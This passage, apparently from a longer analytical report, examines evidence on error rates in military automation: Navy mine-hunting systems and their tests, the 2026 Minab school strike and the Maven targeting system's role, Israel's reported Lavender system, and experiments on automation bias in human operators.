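| DOT&E, upgraded vehicle, 2014–2015 | 22.7 | 54% |
| DOT&E, whole system, 2014–2015 | 18.3 | 47% |

The estimates of 192.5 and 31.3 hours come from the same tests. According to DOT&E, the Navy had counted hours when the vehicle was out of the water and sailors were analysing its data, and had left out several critical failures. These choices account for the sixfold difference. DOT&E's argument is stronger, because time on deck does not test whether the vehicle will fail at sea. By 2015 the Navy's own estimate for the upgraded vehicle was 39 hours, below the 44.4 hours it had calculated for the system before the improvement programme began.

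The last estimate is based on 31 failures in 568 hours. DOT&E gives an 80% confidence interval of 14.4 to 23.6 hours, so chance is very unlikely to explain the shortfall from 75 hours.

In the 2015 trial, one ship with four vehicles averaged five hours of mine-hunting a week. At that pace, the 333 hours of checking in the earlier example would take more than a year. Support crews on shore spent 4,123 working hours on the vehicles to get 107.7 hours of hunting. The Navy accepted that the vehicles failed too often but argued that the system could still do its job, a claim DOT&E called incorrect.

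The Navy cancelled the system in early 2016. It concluded that relying on shore-based test measurements had given "a false sense" of the vehicle's maturity.

### Knifefish and the familiar seabed

Knifefish, one of the Navy's planned replacements, is a self-propelled underwater drone that can also look for mines buried in the seabed. After each mission, machine-learning software sorts its sonar data. The Navy tested it in May 2019 near the entrance to Boston harbour, where sailors ran 12 missions in two areas containing dummy mines.

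DOT&E judged the test adequate for its limited objectives but could not tell how well Knifefish would perform elsewhere. The test waters resembled those in which the developers had trained and tuned the classification software, and the few types of dummy mine were also ones the developers had used.

This overlap probably inflated the result. A learned classifier uses any cues that separate mines from their surroundings in its training images. These include the shape of the mines, but also features of the site, such as how sand ripples look in a sonar image at a certain depth. Both kinds of cue help in the waters where the training images were taken, but only the mine cues carry over to a new strait.

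Suppose the software finds 95% of mines on familiar kinds of seabed and 70% on others. A test held only on familiar seabeds will show a 95% detection rate, but if four-fifths of the drone's wartime missions take place on unfamiliar ones, it will find 75% of mines in wartime. These figures are invented, and nobody has published the real difference between familiar and unfamiliar seabeds for Knifefish.

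The test also produced no data on whether Knifefish could tell mines from clutter and mine-like objects, so it could not establish a false classification density for realistic clutter. Software that marked every object as a mine would have found all the targets. The drone exceeded the Navy's availability requirement but missed its reliability requirement, and hardware failures ended two of its trips.

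DOT&E recommended more tests of Knifefish in environments where the Navy had not yet assessed it. The Navy planned to upgrade the drone before sending it to the fleet, but DOT&E does not list it among the mine-hunting components for fiscal year 2025.

### Retraining in days

If a classifier does poorly on an unfamiliar seabed, the Navy can retrain it with images from that seabed. This used to take about six months. Working with the Defense Innovation Unit, a Pentagon office that brings in commercial technology, the Navy cut the time by 97% to a few days, according to Defense Daily's *Navy, DIU Tout Fast-Paced Retraining Of Automatic Target Recognition For UUVs*. The Navy used the new process in an exercise in autumn 2023.

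gCaptain's *The Wartime Secretary of the Navy* describes how this works in service. Software aboard the drones has mostly taken over the job of telling fish traps from explosives, and sailors review the images that the drones send. The Navy can send the drones a new model by radio when they surface. Missions need 10 fewer sailors and are two days shorter.

This is a gain, because an enemy can introduce a new type of mine in much less than six months. However, neither account gives a detection rate or a false classification density, before or after retraining. Without such figures, readers cannot tell whether the savings in sailors and days come from software that produces fewer false contacts or from less checking of the same contacts.

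Faster retraining also makes it harder for testing to keep up. To show with 95% confidence that a model misses fewer than 5% of mines, testers need it to detect 59 mines in a row. If the Navy issues a new version every week, it must either repeat that test each time or assume that each version is at least as good as the last. That assumption can be wrong, since a model retrained on a new seabed may do worse on an earlier one.

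The retraining also needs correctly labelled images from the new waters, so someone must first identify the objects in them by other means. If sailors label a mine as a fish trap, the new model learns their mistake. Recognition in difficult water was still an open research problem for the Navy when it issued the SBIR call for proposals *Automatic Target Recognition (ATR) in Complex Underwater Environments*, which sought adaptive software because existing algorithms performed worse in such water.

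### The airborne laser and the neutraliser

The Remote Minehunting System was part of a set of equipment for the Littoral Combat Ship, a small, fast warship for coastal waters. Two other parts of the set work from the ship's helicopter. The Airborne Laser Mine Detection System searches for mines near the surface, and the Airborne Mine Neutralization System lowers explosive vehicles that destroy mines.

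In the 2015 tests, the laser did not meet the Navy's detection requirements at all depths, and in some conditions it produced many false contacts. DOT&E was also concerned about how misses affect a commander's judgement. Planning software estimates the remaining danger from the number of mines found and the assumed detection rate. If the crew finds 63 mines and the laser detects 90% of mines, about 7 of 70 remain. If it actually detects 70%, about 27 of 90 remain. A commander who wrongly assumed the 90% rate would send ships through a channel with almost four times as many mines as expected.

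Safety locks, which protect the helicopter from the blast, stopped the neutraliser from attacking mines near the surface. The ship could find these mines with its laser but needed divers or another unit to destroy them. DOT&E concluded that the neutraliser could not neutralise most of the mines in the Navy's threat scenarios.

The Navy fielded both systems in fiscal year 2016 without completing their operational tests. The DoD Inspector General's *Acquisition of the Navy's Mine Countermeasures Mission Package* (2018) warned that the Navy was about to buy units that could not fully perform their missions, and recommended delaying purchases. The Navy replied that the systems had met the requirements in their acquisition documents and had "completed and exceeded expectations" in testing, according to *How Effective Is the LCS Mine Detection Package?* (2018). The inspector general disagreed,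 citing memos that showed the initial operational tests were incomplete. They disagreed partly about which tests count, but meeting acquisition requirements does not establish how many mines a system will miss.

### Certified for the Middle East

The current version of the mine package combines the helicopter systems with an unmanned boat that can tow either a newer sonar, the AN/AQS-20C, or a device that sweeps mines with sound and magnetic fields. The Navy declared the package operational in March 2023, although its operational testing was incomplete, according to DOT&E's *Littoral Combat Ship (LCS)* for fiscal year 2023. The Navy ran no operational tests of the package in the next two fiscal years.

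In June 2025 the Secretary of the Navy nevertheless certified that the ships, together with dive teams and other mobile mine-clearing units, met the requirements for the Middle East. This allowed the Navy to retire its four minesweepers in Bahrain. Three Littoral Combat Ships with the package took their place.

On 13 March 2026, two weeks into the war with Iran, DOT&E's *Littoral Combat Ship (LCS)* for fiscal year 2025 stated that the office could not determine whether the package was effective. The Navy had supplied some data from the fleet's use of the laser and the neutraliser, but not enough, and had told DOT&E that it did not intend to carry out the missing evaluation of the two systems. The package's miss rate and false classification density in realistic use are therefore unknown.

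The evidence on the sweeping device is more definite. It was available only 29% of the time in testing, according to Military Times' *The US has counter mine ships homeported in the Middle East* (2026). A Navy official later said the service had fixed the reliability problems, according to Defense Daily's *Navy Has Fixed UISS Reliability Issues In DOT&E Report*. DOT&E still rated the device unsuitable in 2026, but it based this on its 2022 report, and neither it nor the Navy has offered new test results.

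Ethan Connell, an analyst at George Mason University's Taiwan Security Monitor, told Military Times that in tests in clear water off southern California, the package had sometimes found more mines than were present and sometimes fewer. If so, it produced both false contacts and misses in easy conditions. But Connell gave no numbers, and a few errors of each kind would be normal for any sensor.

Admiral Daryl Caudle, the chief of naval operations, defended the package, calling it "a very, very good package" when it is "full up", according to Navy Times' *Minesweeping technology in the Middle East is a very good package* (2026). That condition is important, given the package's record of breakdowns. Caudle also said that purpose-built ships, like the retired minesweepers, were the best solution.

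The Navy's most convincing argument is that the new ships stay outside the minefield and send in unmanned vehicles and helicopters, whereas the old minesweepers had to enter it with their crews. This protects the sailors even if the new package hunts mines no better than the old ships did. The safety of merchant ships that later use the channel still depends on how many mines the search missed.

### The Strait of Hormuz

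Iran reportedly began laying mines in the Strait of Hormuz around 11 March 2026. Two days later, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth said there was "no clear evidence" of mines there, according to Military Times' *The US has several options to counter Iranian mines* (2026). On 16 March, one of the three ships with the mine countermeasures package was in the Indian Ocean and the other two were in Malaysia.

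US forces then spent about four months clearing the strait. On 27 August, Admiral Brad Cooper of Central Command announced that they had cleared its established shipping lanes. He credited Navy divers, Navy SEALs and US air power, according to *U.S. Military Says It Has Cleared Iran’s Mines From Strait of Hormuz* (Schuler, 2026). *How US used Navy divers, underwater drones to clear Strait of Hormuz* (Stephen N R, 2026) reports that unmanned boats and underwater drones searched the seabed with sonar, and that divers in inflatable boats attached explosives to suspected mines. Drones also destroyed some mines. Neither account mentions the Littoral Combat Ships or their helicopter systems, so the operation is not evidence for or against the package as a whole.

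Neither account gives the number of suspicious objects the sonar reported, the number that proved to be mines or the area searched, all of which are needed to calculate a false classification density. A miss rate would be even harder to establish, because nobody outside Iran knows how many mines there were. The International Maritime Organization put the number in key shipping lanes at about 80, but the only confirmed sighting Stephen N R mentions was by a Pakistani survey vessel in May.

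By early September, maritime authorities had confirmed no mine strikes, although Iran's Revolutionary Guards claimed that a supertanker had hit two mines on 31 August. US forces had by then helped 1,500 vessels through the strait. If none of them hit a mine and the risk was the same for each, the risk per passage was below about 1 in 500, with 95% confidence. At the 2025 traffic level of about 138 vessels a day, a risk of 1 in 500 would mean about two strikes a week. The safe passages are therefore compatible with thorough clearance, poor clearance or a strait that held few mines to begin with.

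On the day of Cooper's announcement, the Joint Maritime Information Center, which advises merchant ships, warned of drifting or uncharted mines in and near the strait's cleared lanes and said that surveys were continuing. War-risk insurance rose to as much as ten times its pre-war price, or about $10 million for a typical supertanker, though the threat of missiles and drones accounts for some of the increase.

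## Maven and the Minab school strike, 2026: outdated data in an AI targeting system

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the US war with Iran, US cruise missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, in southern Iran, and killed more than 150 people, most of them children. The school stood on land that had once been part of an Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps naval base, and US targeting records still listed it as a naval facility. The record had been wrong for years, whereas the old data shown as current on USS Gettysburg was an IFF symbol marking a place that an aircraft had just left.

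US Central Command had prepared its target list with the Maven Smart System, software that combines intelligence from many sources and uses AI to help staff find, rank and strike targets. Officials, Maven's maker and outside experts have since disagreed about how much the software contributed to the strike.

### What Maven takes in and where people approve

The Pentagon started Project Maven in 2017 to analyse drone video with AI. The project now covers several lines of work, and the Maven Smart System, a platform made by the software company Palantir, combines their results. Central Command's version drew on 179 data sources in 2024, according to *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, an explainer from the Washington think tank CSIS, and the number has since risen. The inputs include satellite images, drone video, radar, intercepted signals and documents.

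Maven's image-recognition models search imagery for objects such as tanks and aircraft, and the platform draws a yellow box around each potential target. Its map also outlines friendly forces, schools, hospitals and other no-strike zones in blue, according to *U.S. Deploys AI-Assisted Targeting*, a summary of earlier Bloomberg reporting. At the time of the strike, Anthropic's language model Claude helped staff search and summarise documents. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* reports that Claude also suggested about 1,000 targets on the first day of the war, but The New York Times (2026) reported that it does not directly create targets and instead helps to identify points of interest.

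Analysts review the labels that the models assign. A user can then select a target, compare the aircraft or missiles that could reach it, and order the strike from the same screen. More people handle targets chosen in advance. The Los Angeles Times' *Inside the U.S. ‘kill chain’ that destroyed an Iranian school* (2026), a Bloomberg investigation, lists intelligence analysts, imagery specialists, targeting staff, lawyers, commanders and launch crews. Maven is used after the first intelligence inputs and before the later reviews.

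Maven's main benefit is speed. In exercises in 2023 and 2024, the Army's 18th Airborne Corps used Maven to match the performance of a targeting cell from the 2003 invasion of Iraq, with about 20 people instead of more than 2,000. CSET's *Building the Tech Coalition* describes how troops in these exercises worked through each step from finding a potential target to firing live rounds at practice targets. These exercises test speed well but are unlikely to expose an outdated record, because the organisers know what the practice targets are.

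Fast approval can also become a formality. *How the U.S. Military Learned to Embrace AI Warfare* (Kraus, 2026) quotes an officer who described quickly agreeing with the algorithm: "Accept. Accept. Accept." The officer approved each output, as the rules required, but at that pace could hardly have looked for information the software lacked.

### Accuracy figures from 2017 onwards

The first public accuracy figures for Maven come from a trial in late 2017, in which its software analysed video from a small ScanEagle drone at an undisclosed location in the Middle East. Government Executive's *The Pentagon’s New Artificial Intelligence Is Already Hunting Terrorists* reports that a few days into the trial, the software correctly identified people, cars and types of building about 60% of the time. After just over a week and six revisions, the figure was about 80%. The developers had trained the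 software on archived video from the Middle East, but the trial area had more scrub, fewer buildings and unfamiliar animals. The 80% figure probably overstates how well the same version would have done elsewhere, because the developers had just adjusted the software to the trial area.

Katrina Manson's book *Project Maven* (2026) describes that year less favourably. According to Kraus's review of the book, special operations troops in Somalia found the software useless and disconnected it. A contractor later helped them get some use out of it, but more than half of its detections were still wrong. *Point, click, destroy* (2026), another review of the book, says the software labelled clouds as flying school buses.

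The two accounts may describe different deployments, but both could be true of the same software because the rates can have different denominators. Suppose a video shows 100 vehicles, and the software finds 60 of them but also marks 70 other objects as vehicles. It has found 60% of the vehicles, but 70 of its 130 detections, or 54%, are wrong. The published 60% comes without a count of false detections, so readers can't use it to calculate the predictive value, which is the share of detections that are correct.

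In later tests, Maven identified objects correctly about 60% of the time, compared with 84% for human analysts working with the 18th Airborne Corps. It was less accurate outside the deserts that dominated its training data. According to Manson's figures, models that succeeded 70% of the time in Afghanistan did so only 30% of the time in the Philippines, where people stood out less against thick jungle. In Ukraine, the algorithms performed poorly in snow and on tanks that had lost their turrets.

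Maven still produced ten incorrect detections per square kilometre assessed long after it was deployed there. This is the same kind of measure as the mine hunters' false classification density. At that rate, a search of 50 square kilometres would give analysts 500 false detections to reject.

Such software can be useful even if it scores lower than a person, because it can process far more images. In one case from Manson's book, an analyst took 40 seconds to notice a shepherd walking into view just before a planned drone strike. When the team later ran Maven on the same video, it detected the shepherd in less than a second. This single case doesn't show how often Maven would miss a shepherd.

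All of these figures are now out of date. CSIS reports that Maven's performance has improved dramatically since the 2023–2024 exercises but gives no accuracy figure, and neither the Pentagon nor Palantir appears to have published one. The newer public figures are about speed. One official told Manson that language models had made targeting five times faster, which would allow the United States to identify and hit 5,000 targets a day.

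### A school inside an old compound

In 2013, satellite images showed the school building and the naval base inside one compound. SAN's *US commanders ignored warnings before approving strike that hit Iranian school* reports that by 2016 a fence separated them and the school had its own entrance. An image from 2018 shows brightly painted walls, a football pitch and play markings on the ground. Air Force Times, citing Reuters, notes that the school also had a website and was active on social media. Any of this public information could have served as an independent check on the military record.

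The Los Angeles Times' *U.S. analyst’s missed remark surfaced in inquiry into deadly Iran school strike* (2026), an earlier Bloomberg article, reports that at least one US analyst noticed the changes and entered a remark about them in a digital intelligence tool in 2019. The tool was not connected to the official database the military uses to develop targets, and the remark never reached commanders. Staff reviewed the same building several more times over the following years, but nobody updated the database.

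That database, MIDB, dates from the 1980s and often relies on manual input. In 2020 the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, found it "unable to meet current needs". The Pentagon is years behind schedule in replacing it with a more automated system, MARS. MIDB was still the authoritative source under the Pentagon's targeting doctrine as revised in April 2026.

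MIDB holds the national lists of both targets and no-strike sites. If Maven's blue outlines depend on it, a school recorded as a naval facility would have had no outline. A reviewer who saw no protected site on the map would have been reassured, even though the map only repeated the database's mistake.

The military had dealt with outdated records before. In the mid-2010s, some of its data on Syria was 10 or 20 years old. When relations with North Korea worsened in 2017, staff needed more than a year to update the critical information on several thousand outdated targets there. Aydogan (2026), in *US officers ignored intelligence alerts before fatal school strike in Iran*, reports that CNN's sources said much of the intelligence behind the opening targets in Iran was more than ten years old. Analysts had reportedly updated mobile and higher-threat sites first, which makes sense for missile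 launchers because they can move within hours. But a building can change its use without moving, so its record can have accurate coordinates and the wrong label.

### The evidence that the missiles were American

Public evidence independent of the inquiry points to US responsibility. According to Just Security, a law and policy forum, the investigative group Bellingcat located a video of a Tomahawk cruise missile hitting the neighbouring naval facility on the same day, and munitions experts found missile fragments consistent with a Tomahawk. The United States is the only country in the war known to have the missile. The New York Times used satellite images and verified videos to show that a precision strike had badly damaged the school at about the same time as the attacks on the base.

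Accounts still differ on the number of strikes. Officials told Bloomberg that two Tomahawks hit the school and its grounds, but Just Security's reconstruction includes a third strike, probably nearby.

Counts of the dead differ too. Iranian state media reported that 168 children and 14 teachers were killed, or 182 people in all. Amnesty International counted 156 dead, including 120 children, according to SAN. In September, Bloomberg reported more than 150 dead, including at least 123 children. In November, Iran's Press TV gave a total of 168 dead, including 123 children aged 7 to 12, according to *Iran Launches Legal Action Against US Over Deadly Minab School Strike* (2026), from the Russian state outlet Sputnik. Given this last count, the earlier figure of 168 may have been the total number killed rather than the number of children, which would make the estimates much closer than they first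 appear.

The US government has not publicly accepted responsibility. In July, President Trump told Fox News that perhaps nobody would ever be able to say what happened. In September, a UN fact-finding mission found reasonable grounds to believe that the strike was a war crime. It concluded that the United States had not done everything feasible to verify that the school was a military target, and that this failure "went beyond negligence".

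### An inquiry that remains unpublished

Admiral Cooper of Central Command ordered an investigation in March and appointed an Air Force general from outside the command to lead it. The findings reached Central Command in April. Officials said in September that the report had been nearly complete for several months. In mid-October, Defense Secretary Hegseth's advisers told Pentagon staff they intended to withhold the report at least until after the November midterm elections, according to The Straits Times' *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms*. The elections have passed with no public sign that the Pentagon has released it. Draft defence bills in both chambers of Congress would compel the Pentagon to hand over the report.

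After a notable strike, analysts usually assess the damage in three stages, and the third stage reviews all the relevant imagery and intelligence. Cohen (2026), in *US military hasn’t conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike*, reports that nobody had ordered this third stage by early July. One US official said the investigation was meant to replace it. Cohen's sources replied that the two could have run at the same time, and that commanders still bombing Iran could have used the lessons from the review.

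Most public information about the causes comes from unnamed people, some of them directly involved in the investigation. Outsiders cannot check what these people left out. They told Bloomberg that the strike resulted from many small failures. The administration wanted an overwhelming first assault, and US forces hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. This left less time to finalise targets. Staff used Maven to do in several minutes much of the list-building that had taken hours in past wars.

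The Pentagon's civilian-harm specialists did not review the site. Hegseth had cut their numbers by roughly 90%, and Central Command's team had shrunk from ten people to one. Their review was routine but not mandatory. The officials were unsure whether it would have caught the error. It had a reasonable chance, because the reviewers also map the civilians around a target and so would not have started from the military label. But one person could not have reviewed the whole list, since at half an hour per target, 1,000 targets would take 500 hours, or more than 12 working weeks.

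By the same arithmetic, a team of twenty could probably have done a basic check with 25 hours of work each. The target list had existed for years, and planners had at least days before the attack, whereas the Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado had about a minute.

Officials could also use an optional procedure called target vetting to review new imagery and any disagreements about what a target is. A former senior intelligence official told Bloomberg that skipping it for the opening day of a war would be "unthinkable". Central Command vetted targets before the war, but it is unclear whether it used this optional procedure, according to The Decoder.

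CNN's sources said that the targeting system carried warnings that some records were old and needed review, and that senior commanders approved strikes anyway to save time. Two of them said this contributed directly to the school strike. Their account seems to conflict with The New Indian Express, which, retelling Bloomberg's findings, reports that confidence in the site's military classification stayed high through every review. Both may be true, because a warning about a record's age does not change the classification in it, and if hundreds of targets carried the same warning, it would not have drawn attention to this one.

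### Software, data and the people who used them

Officials in the investigation told Bloomberg that some Central Command staff relied too much on Maven's AI. These staff expected it to flag old information or inconsistencies in the intelligence behind a target, though the officials could not explain why. Such overreliance would be a form of automation bias.

Palantir replied that it "is not responsible for the underlying data nor identifying intelligence deficiencies" and that there was no evidence its software was at fault. People familiar with the contracts agreed that the government is mainly responsible for data quality, but added that users of tools like Maven often come to understand them differently from how the contract describes them.

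Palantir's position is reasonable on who must keep the records accurate, but it does not settle whether the system as a whole was safe to use. Some staff apparently relied on Maven to compensate for old data, while Palantir relied on the government to supply data that was good enough. Each assumed the other would provide a safeguard that was in fact missing, and a failure mode analysis would probably have revealed this gap.

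Others blamed people. In *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (Albergotti, 2026), former military officials said that analysts had failed to recognise changes in satellite images and had either missed public information about the school or not added it to the database. The base was a "deliberate" target, which planners select in advance, whereas the military mostly uses AI to find unknown or moving targets. Officials also told The New York Times in March that new technology was unlikely to have caused the error. Jack Shanahan, the retired general who first led Project Maven, later said there was no excuse for a command that failed to verify its intelligence.

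The age of the images supports this view. Targeting staff were reportedly using seven-year-old imagery, which would date it to about 2019. The walls and play markings were there by 2018, so unless the images were poor, they should have shown a school. In that case, someone either did not look closely or trusted the label over the picture.

But the officials who cleared AI of blame in March spoke before the investigation had delivered its findings. Albergotti also argues that AI would probably not have made this mistake, because an internet search could have found the school. Such software may be capable of that, but Maven was in use, and nobody has reported that anyone set it to search for civilian sites on the target list. Klare (2026), in *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*, reports that the Pentagon relied on Maven to identify top-priority targets, so Maven did more than store records.

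The evidence fits a human error that software passed along. Analysts created the wrong label and failed to correct it. Maven then helped staff turn the old list into approved targets so fast that few people looked at each one, and some staff believed Maven was checking things that they were not checking themselves. Without the published report, it is impossible to say how many staff believed this or whether any of them handled the school.

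### A question that object recognition does not ask

Maven's accuracy tests measure how often a model correctly names an object in an image, such as a truck or a building, so even a perfect score would not have predicted the strike. At Minab, the label "naval facility" came from a database record. A model could have correctly outlined and measured the building and counted the cars outside without contradicting the record, because a school and a barracks can both be two-storey buildings.

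The missiles also went where planners had sent them, so a test of their accuracy would have counted the strike as a success. The relevant error rate is the share of target records that no longer describe what is at the location. In a simple model, that share is:

s = 1 − (1 − c)^t

Here c is the share of sites that change from military to civilian use each year, and t is the number of years since someone last checked them. If only one site in 1,000 changes each year, then after ten years without a check s is about 1%, and a list of 1,000 targets would contain about ten civilian sites. If someone had checked every site within the past month, the expected number would be less than 0.1. The value of c is invented, but the formula doesn't include the recognition score, so raising that score from 60% to 99% would leave the ten civilian sites on the list.

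Nobody has published the actual share of wrong targets among the strikes on Iran. One school among more than 1,000 targets would be about 0.1%, but this counts only an error that became widely known. A missile that destroyed an abandoned warehouse still listed as an arms depot would also have hit a wrong target, and few people outside the military would know.

Testers could estimate the share of wrong records before a war by drawing a random sample of target records and comparing each with current images and public sources. If all 299 records in a sample were correct, a list of 1,000 targets could still contain up to about ten wrong ones, at 95% confidence. Sampling can therefore help show whether a list is too old to use, but each target would still need to be checked.

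### Software that looks for inconsistencies

After the strike, Palantir added functions to Maven that re-examine the intelligence behind a target and flag inconsistencies or facts that would disqualify it. A person familiar with the work told Bloomberg that the functions had already caught some anomalies. In June, the Pentagon also introduced an AI project similar to an automated check against public sources such as Google Maps, which would send anomalies to a person for review.

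No detection or false alarm rate is public for either. Suppose that 10 of 1,000 targets are out of date, and that the software flags 90% of those and 5% of the sound ones. It would catch 9 outdated targets, miss one, and flag about 50 sound ones, so its predictive value would be only about 15%. That would still be useful, because a false alarm here leads to a second check rather than a death. At half an hour each, the 59 flagged targets would take about 30 hours to check, against 500 hours for the full list.

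For this to work, the software has to use information from outside the targeting database, and commanders have to act on its flags. If the software can read the school's website or the tool that held the 2019 remark, it can compare them with the record, but if it only rereads the record, it will find nothing wrong. If CNN's sources are right, commanders overrode warnings about old data before the strike. Staff may also treat a target without a flag as verified. Before the strike, some wrongly expected Maven to find old data. Now that it does look for such errors, they have more reason to rely on it, although it will still miss some.

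### Lavender and the twenty-second check

By contrast, the Israeli military had apparently measured the error rate of Lavender, a system it reportedly used in Gaza. Yuval Abraham reported in +972 Magazine in April 2024, based on interviews with six Israeli intelligence officers, that Lavender used surveillance data to mark as many as 37,000 people as suspected militants. According to the officers, staff checked a random sample of several hundred and found that about 90% of the labels were correct. The army then approved wide use of the lists, and officers often spent about 20 seconds on each target before authorising a strike, mainly to confirm that the target was a man.

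A sample of that size gives a fairly precise estimate. If 30 of 300 labels were wrong, the 95% interval for the error rate would run from about 7% to 14%. At a 10% error rate, about 3,700 of 37,000 people would be labeled wrongly. Checking the target's sex would catch only the mislabeled women, and a civilian man whose phone use resembled a militant's would pass. On this account, commanders knew from the audit how often to expect an error but did not give the officers enough time or information to find one.

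The Israeli military denied that it uses an AI system that identifies terrorist operatives or predicts whether a person is one. It described Lavender as a database for cross-referencing intelligence sources, not a list of people it may attack, and said that analysts must independently examine each target. The military has not published records showing how long those examinations took, and Abraham's sources are anonymous, so outsiders cannot confirm either the 10% or the 20-second figure.

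## Experiments on people checking automated identifications

Knowing a system's error rate, as commanders using Lavender reportedly did, helps only if the people who check its outputs can act on that knowledge. Psychologists have studied this by giving people an imperfect automated aid, telling some of them how often it errs, and recording when they follow it.

People can rely on automation too much or too little. Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, divide the first error, automation bias, into errors of commission, in which someone follows a wrong output, and errors of omission, in which someone fails to act because the system raised no alert. The opposite error, algorithm aversion, is rejecting an automated output in favour of one's own judgement even when the automation is more reliable. They give USS Vincennes as an example of aversion and write that Aegis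 had identified the aircraft as a civilian airliner. The inquiry does not support that claim, because identifying the type of aircraft remained the crew's job.

### Telling people how often the aid is wrong

The most direct tests come from Canadian research on identification aids for infantry. A device on a soldier's rifle sends a query, and a transponder on a friendly soldier's helmet answers it. Like IFF on ships, the system can identify only friends, so anyone who doesn't answer remains "unknown".

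In *Trust and Reliance on an Automated Combat Identification System* (2009), Wang, Jamieson and Hollands had 24 people decide whether to shoot at figures in a simulation, with and without an automated identification aid. Enemies made up 67% of "unknown" figures in one condition and 80% in another. The researchers told half of the participants how reliable the aid was and left the others to judge its reliability for themselves.

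They measured reliance by response bias, which is how much evidence a person needs before shooting. Suppose that shooting a friend and sparing an enemy are equally bad, and that p is the chance that an "unknown" is an enemy. The best rule is then to shoot if what the person sees is at least this many times as likely to come from an enemy as from a friend:

k = (1 − p) ÷ p

When the aid is 67% reliable, k is 0.49, and when it is 80% reliable, k is 0.25. A person using the more reliable aid should therefore need about half as much evidence. Participants who knew the aid's reliability adjusted their bias to it more appropriately than those who did not. Participants' reliance on the aid correlated with their trust in it, but not with their beliefs about its reliability.

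Such a rate is hard to learn from experience. If 24 of the first 30 "unknown" figures turn out to be enemies, the 95% interval for the true rate is about 61% to 92%, so the user still cannot rule out 67%. Watchstanders at sea have even less evidence, because they often never find out what a contact was.

However, a reliability figure learned in training can be wrong during an operation. The chance that a silent contact is hostile can change within hours, as it probably did around USS Gettysburg. Neyedli, Hollands and Jamieson (2011), in *Beyond Identity*, therefore tested ways of showing the aid's reliability on the display. They drew it as a pie chart or a mesh pattern, and either merged it with the identity signal or showed it separately. Participants relied on the aid more appropriately when the display merged the two, perhaps because they could take in both at a glance. Such a display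 still needs a source for the reliability figure, and a system that can't detect that its IFF is failing would show the wrong figure.

In Motherboard's *Can Soldiers Trust Guns That Tell Them Where to Shoot*, Hollands described a later study in which participants who knew about an aid's bias tended to follow it. A user who knows that an aid calls too many figures hostile should demand more evidence before shooting, but these participants apparently did the reverse.

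*The role of trust in automation reliance* (Dzindolet, Peterson and colleagues, 2003) reports three studies in which students at Cameron University in Oklahoma looked at slides of terrain at Fort Sill, a nearby Army base, and decided with an automated aid's help whether each slide showed a camouflaged soldier. The students considered the aid trustworthy at first. After seeing it make mistakes, they distrusted even reliable aids, unless the researchers had explained why the aid might err. The explanation increased both trust and reliance, even when they were unwarranted.

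A likely reason is that an explanation makes errors seem understandable without showing how common they are. "The detector sometimes mistakes a tree's shadow for a person" is true whether the detector does so once a year or on every tenth slide. An operator who hears about a failure mode also needs to know its rate, or the warning may reassure them. Even with the rate, the operator doesn't know which outputs to doubt.

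### Identifying aircraft in nine countries

*Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) reports the largest experiment on automation bias in a military setting. About 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, Russia and China, decided whether pictured aircraft belonged to their own military or an adversary's. They practised on five aircraft with feedback, then identified ten more that were partly hidden, with 10 or 7 seconds for each.

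After each answer, most participants received a recommendation from an AI algorithm or a human analyst and could change their answer. The researchers described the source either as extensively tested and trained or as still undergoing testing, and they randomized whether the recommendation was right. In a control condition, participants received no advice and their first answer stood.

Participants changed their answer in 23% of the rounds with advice. Advice that is randomly right half the time will disagree with about half of anyone's answers, regardless of skill. If participants rarely changed an answer that the advice confirmed, they changed their answer in nearly half of the rounds where it disagreed with them.

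People's background in AI had a moderate effect on how often they switched their answers after advice from an AI. Horowitz and Kahn combined knowledge, familiarity and experience into an index and estimated the probability of switching at 20% for people with the least background, 25% for those in the middle and 16% for those with the most. They interpret this as a version of the Dunning–Kruger effect, in which people who know a little about a subject are overconfident. The estimate for people with the most background is less certain because there were few of them, and only 25 of the 9,000 participants answered both AI knowledge questions correctly.

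Other things being equal, participants were only 1.7 percentage points more likely to switch if the researchers described the algorithm as extensively tested. The description mattered even less to people with below-median trust in AI. A vague assurance of quality therefore seems to influence people much less than the specific percentages that Wang and colleagues gave.

The researchers also randomised the descriptions separately from how often the aids were right, so participants could not become more accurate by following the "extensively tested" aid more often. The experiment therefore shows that people respond to a claim about reliability, but it cannot show whether a true claim makes them more accurate. It also suggests that people would follow a false claim, such as an error rate measured in calm weather and quoted in a storm.

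Switching is also an imperfect measure of automation bias because someone who can hardly tell the aircraft apart has good reason to accept advice from a source that seems competent. Participants correctly identified an average of 2.65 of the five practice aircraft, and guessing would give 2.5. Those who did best in practice switched 18% of the time after advice from an AI, compared with over 25% for those who got every practice aircraft wrong.

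### When the aid recommends a decision

How much an aid's errors impair users' performance also depends on whether the aid presents information or recommends what to do. In *Effects of Imperfect Automation on Decision Making in a Simulated Command and Control Task*, Rovira, McGarry and Parasuraman (2007) had 18 participants match enemy targets with friendly units that could attack them. One aid only organised the relevant information, while three others recommended decisions in varying detail. The aids were right either 60% or 80% of the time.

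Participants decided faster when the automation was correct. When aids that were right 80% of the time erred, those that recommended decisions reduced accuracy more than the one that organised information. With aids that were right 60% of the time, both kinds reduced accuracy. One explanation is that participants who saw an aid succeed 80% of the time stopped checking the data behind its recommendations, while those using the information aid still had to decide for themselves.

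Better automation can therefore make each remaining error more dangerous. Kahn and colleagues cite a review that similarly found people made more automation-bias errors with aids that were constantly accurate than with aids whose accuracy varied. Total harm can still fall because errors become rarer, but by less than the drop in the aid's error rate would suggest.

Rovira and colleagues recommended that designers who cannot guarantee reliable decision aids let users inspect the raw data. This is sensible advice for a system like Maven, but it helps only if the user has time to look and the raw data would reveal the error.

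### Students, cadets and trained crews

The 2026 study by Kahn and colleagues casts doubt on Horowitz and Kahn's argument that there was no reason to expect the public to differ from the people who would identify aircraft in a real national security situation. Kahn's team repeated the experiment in May 2025 with 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, and compared them with 702 members of the original sample who were at most 25 and had attended university.

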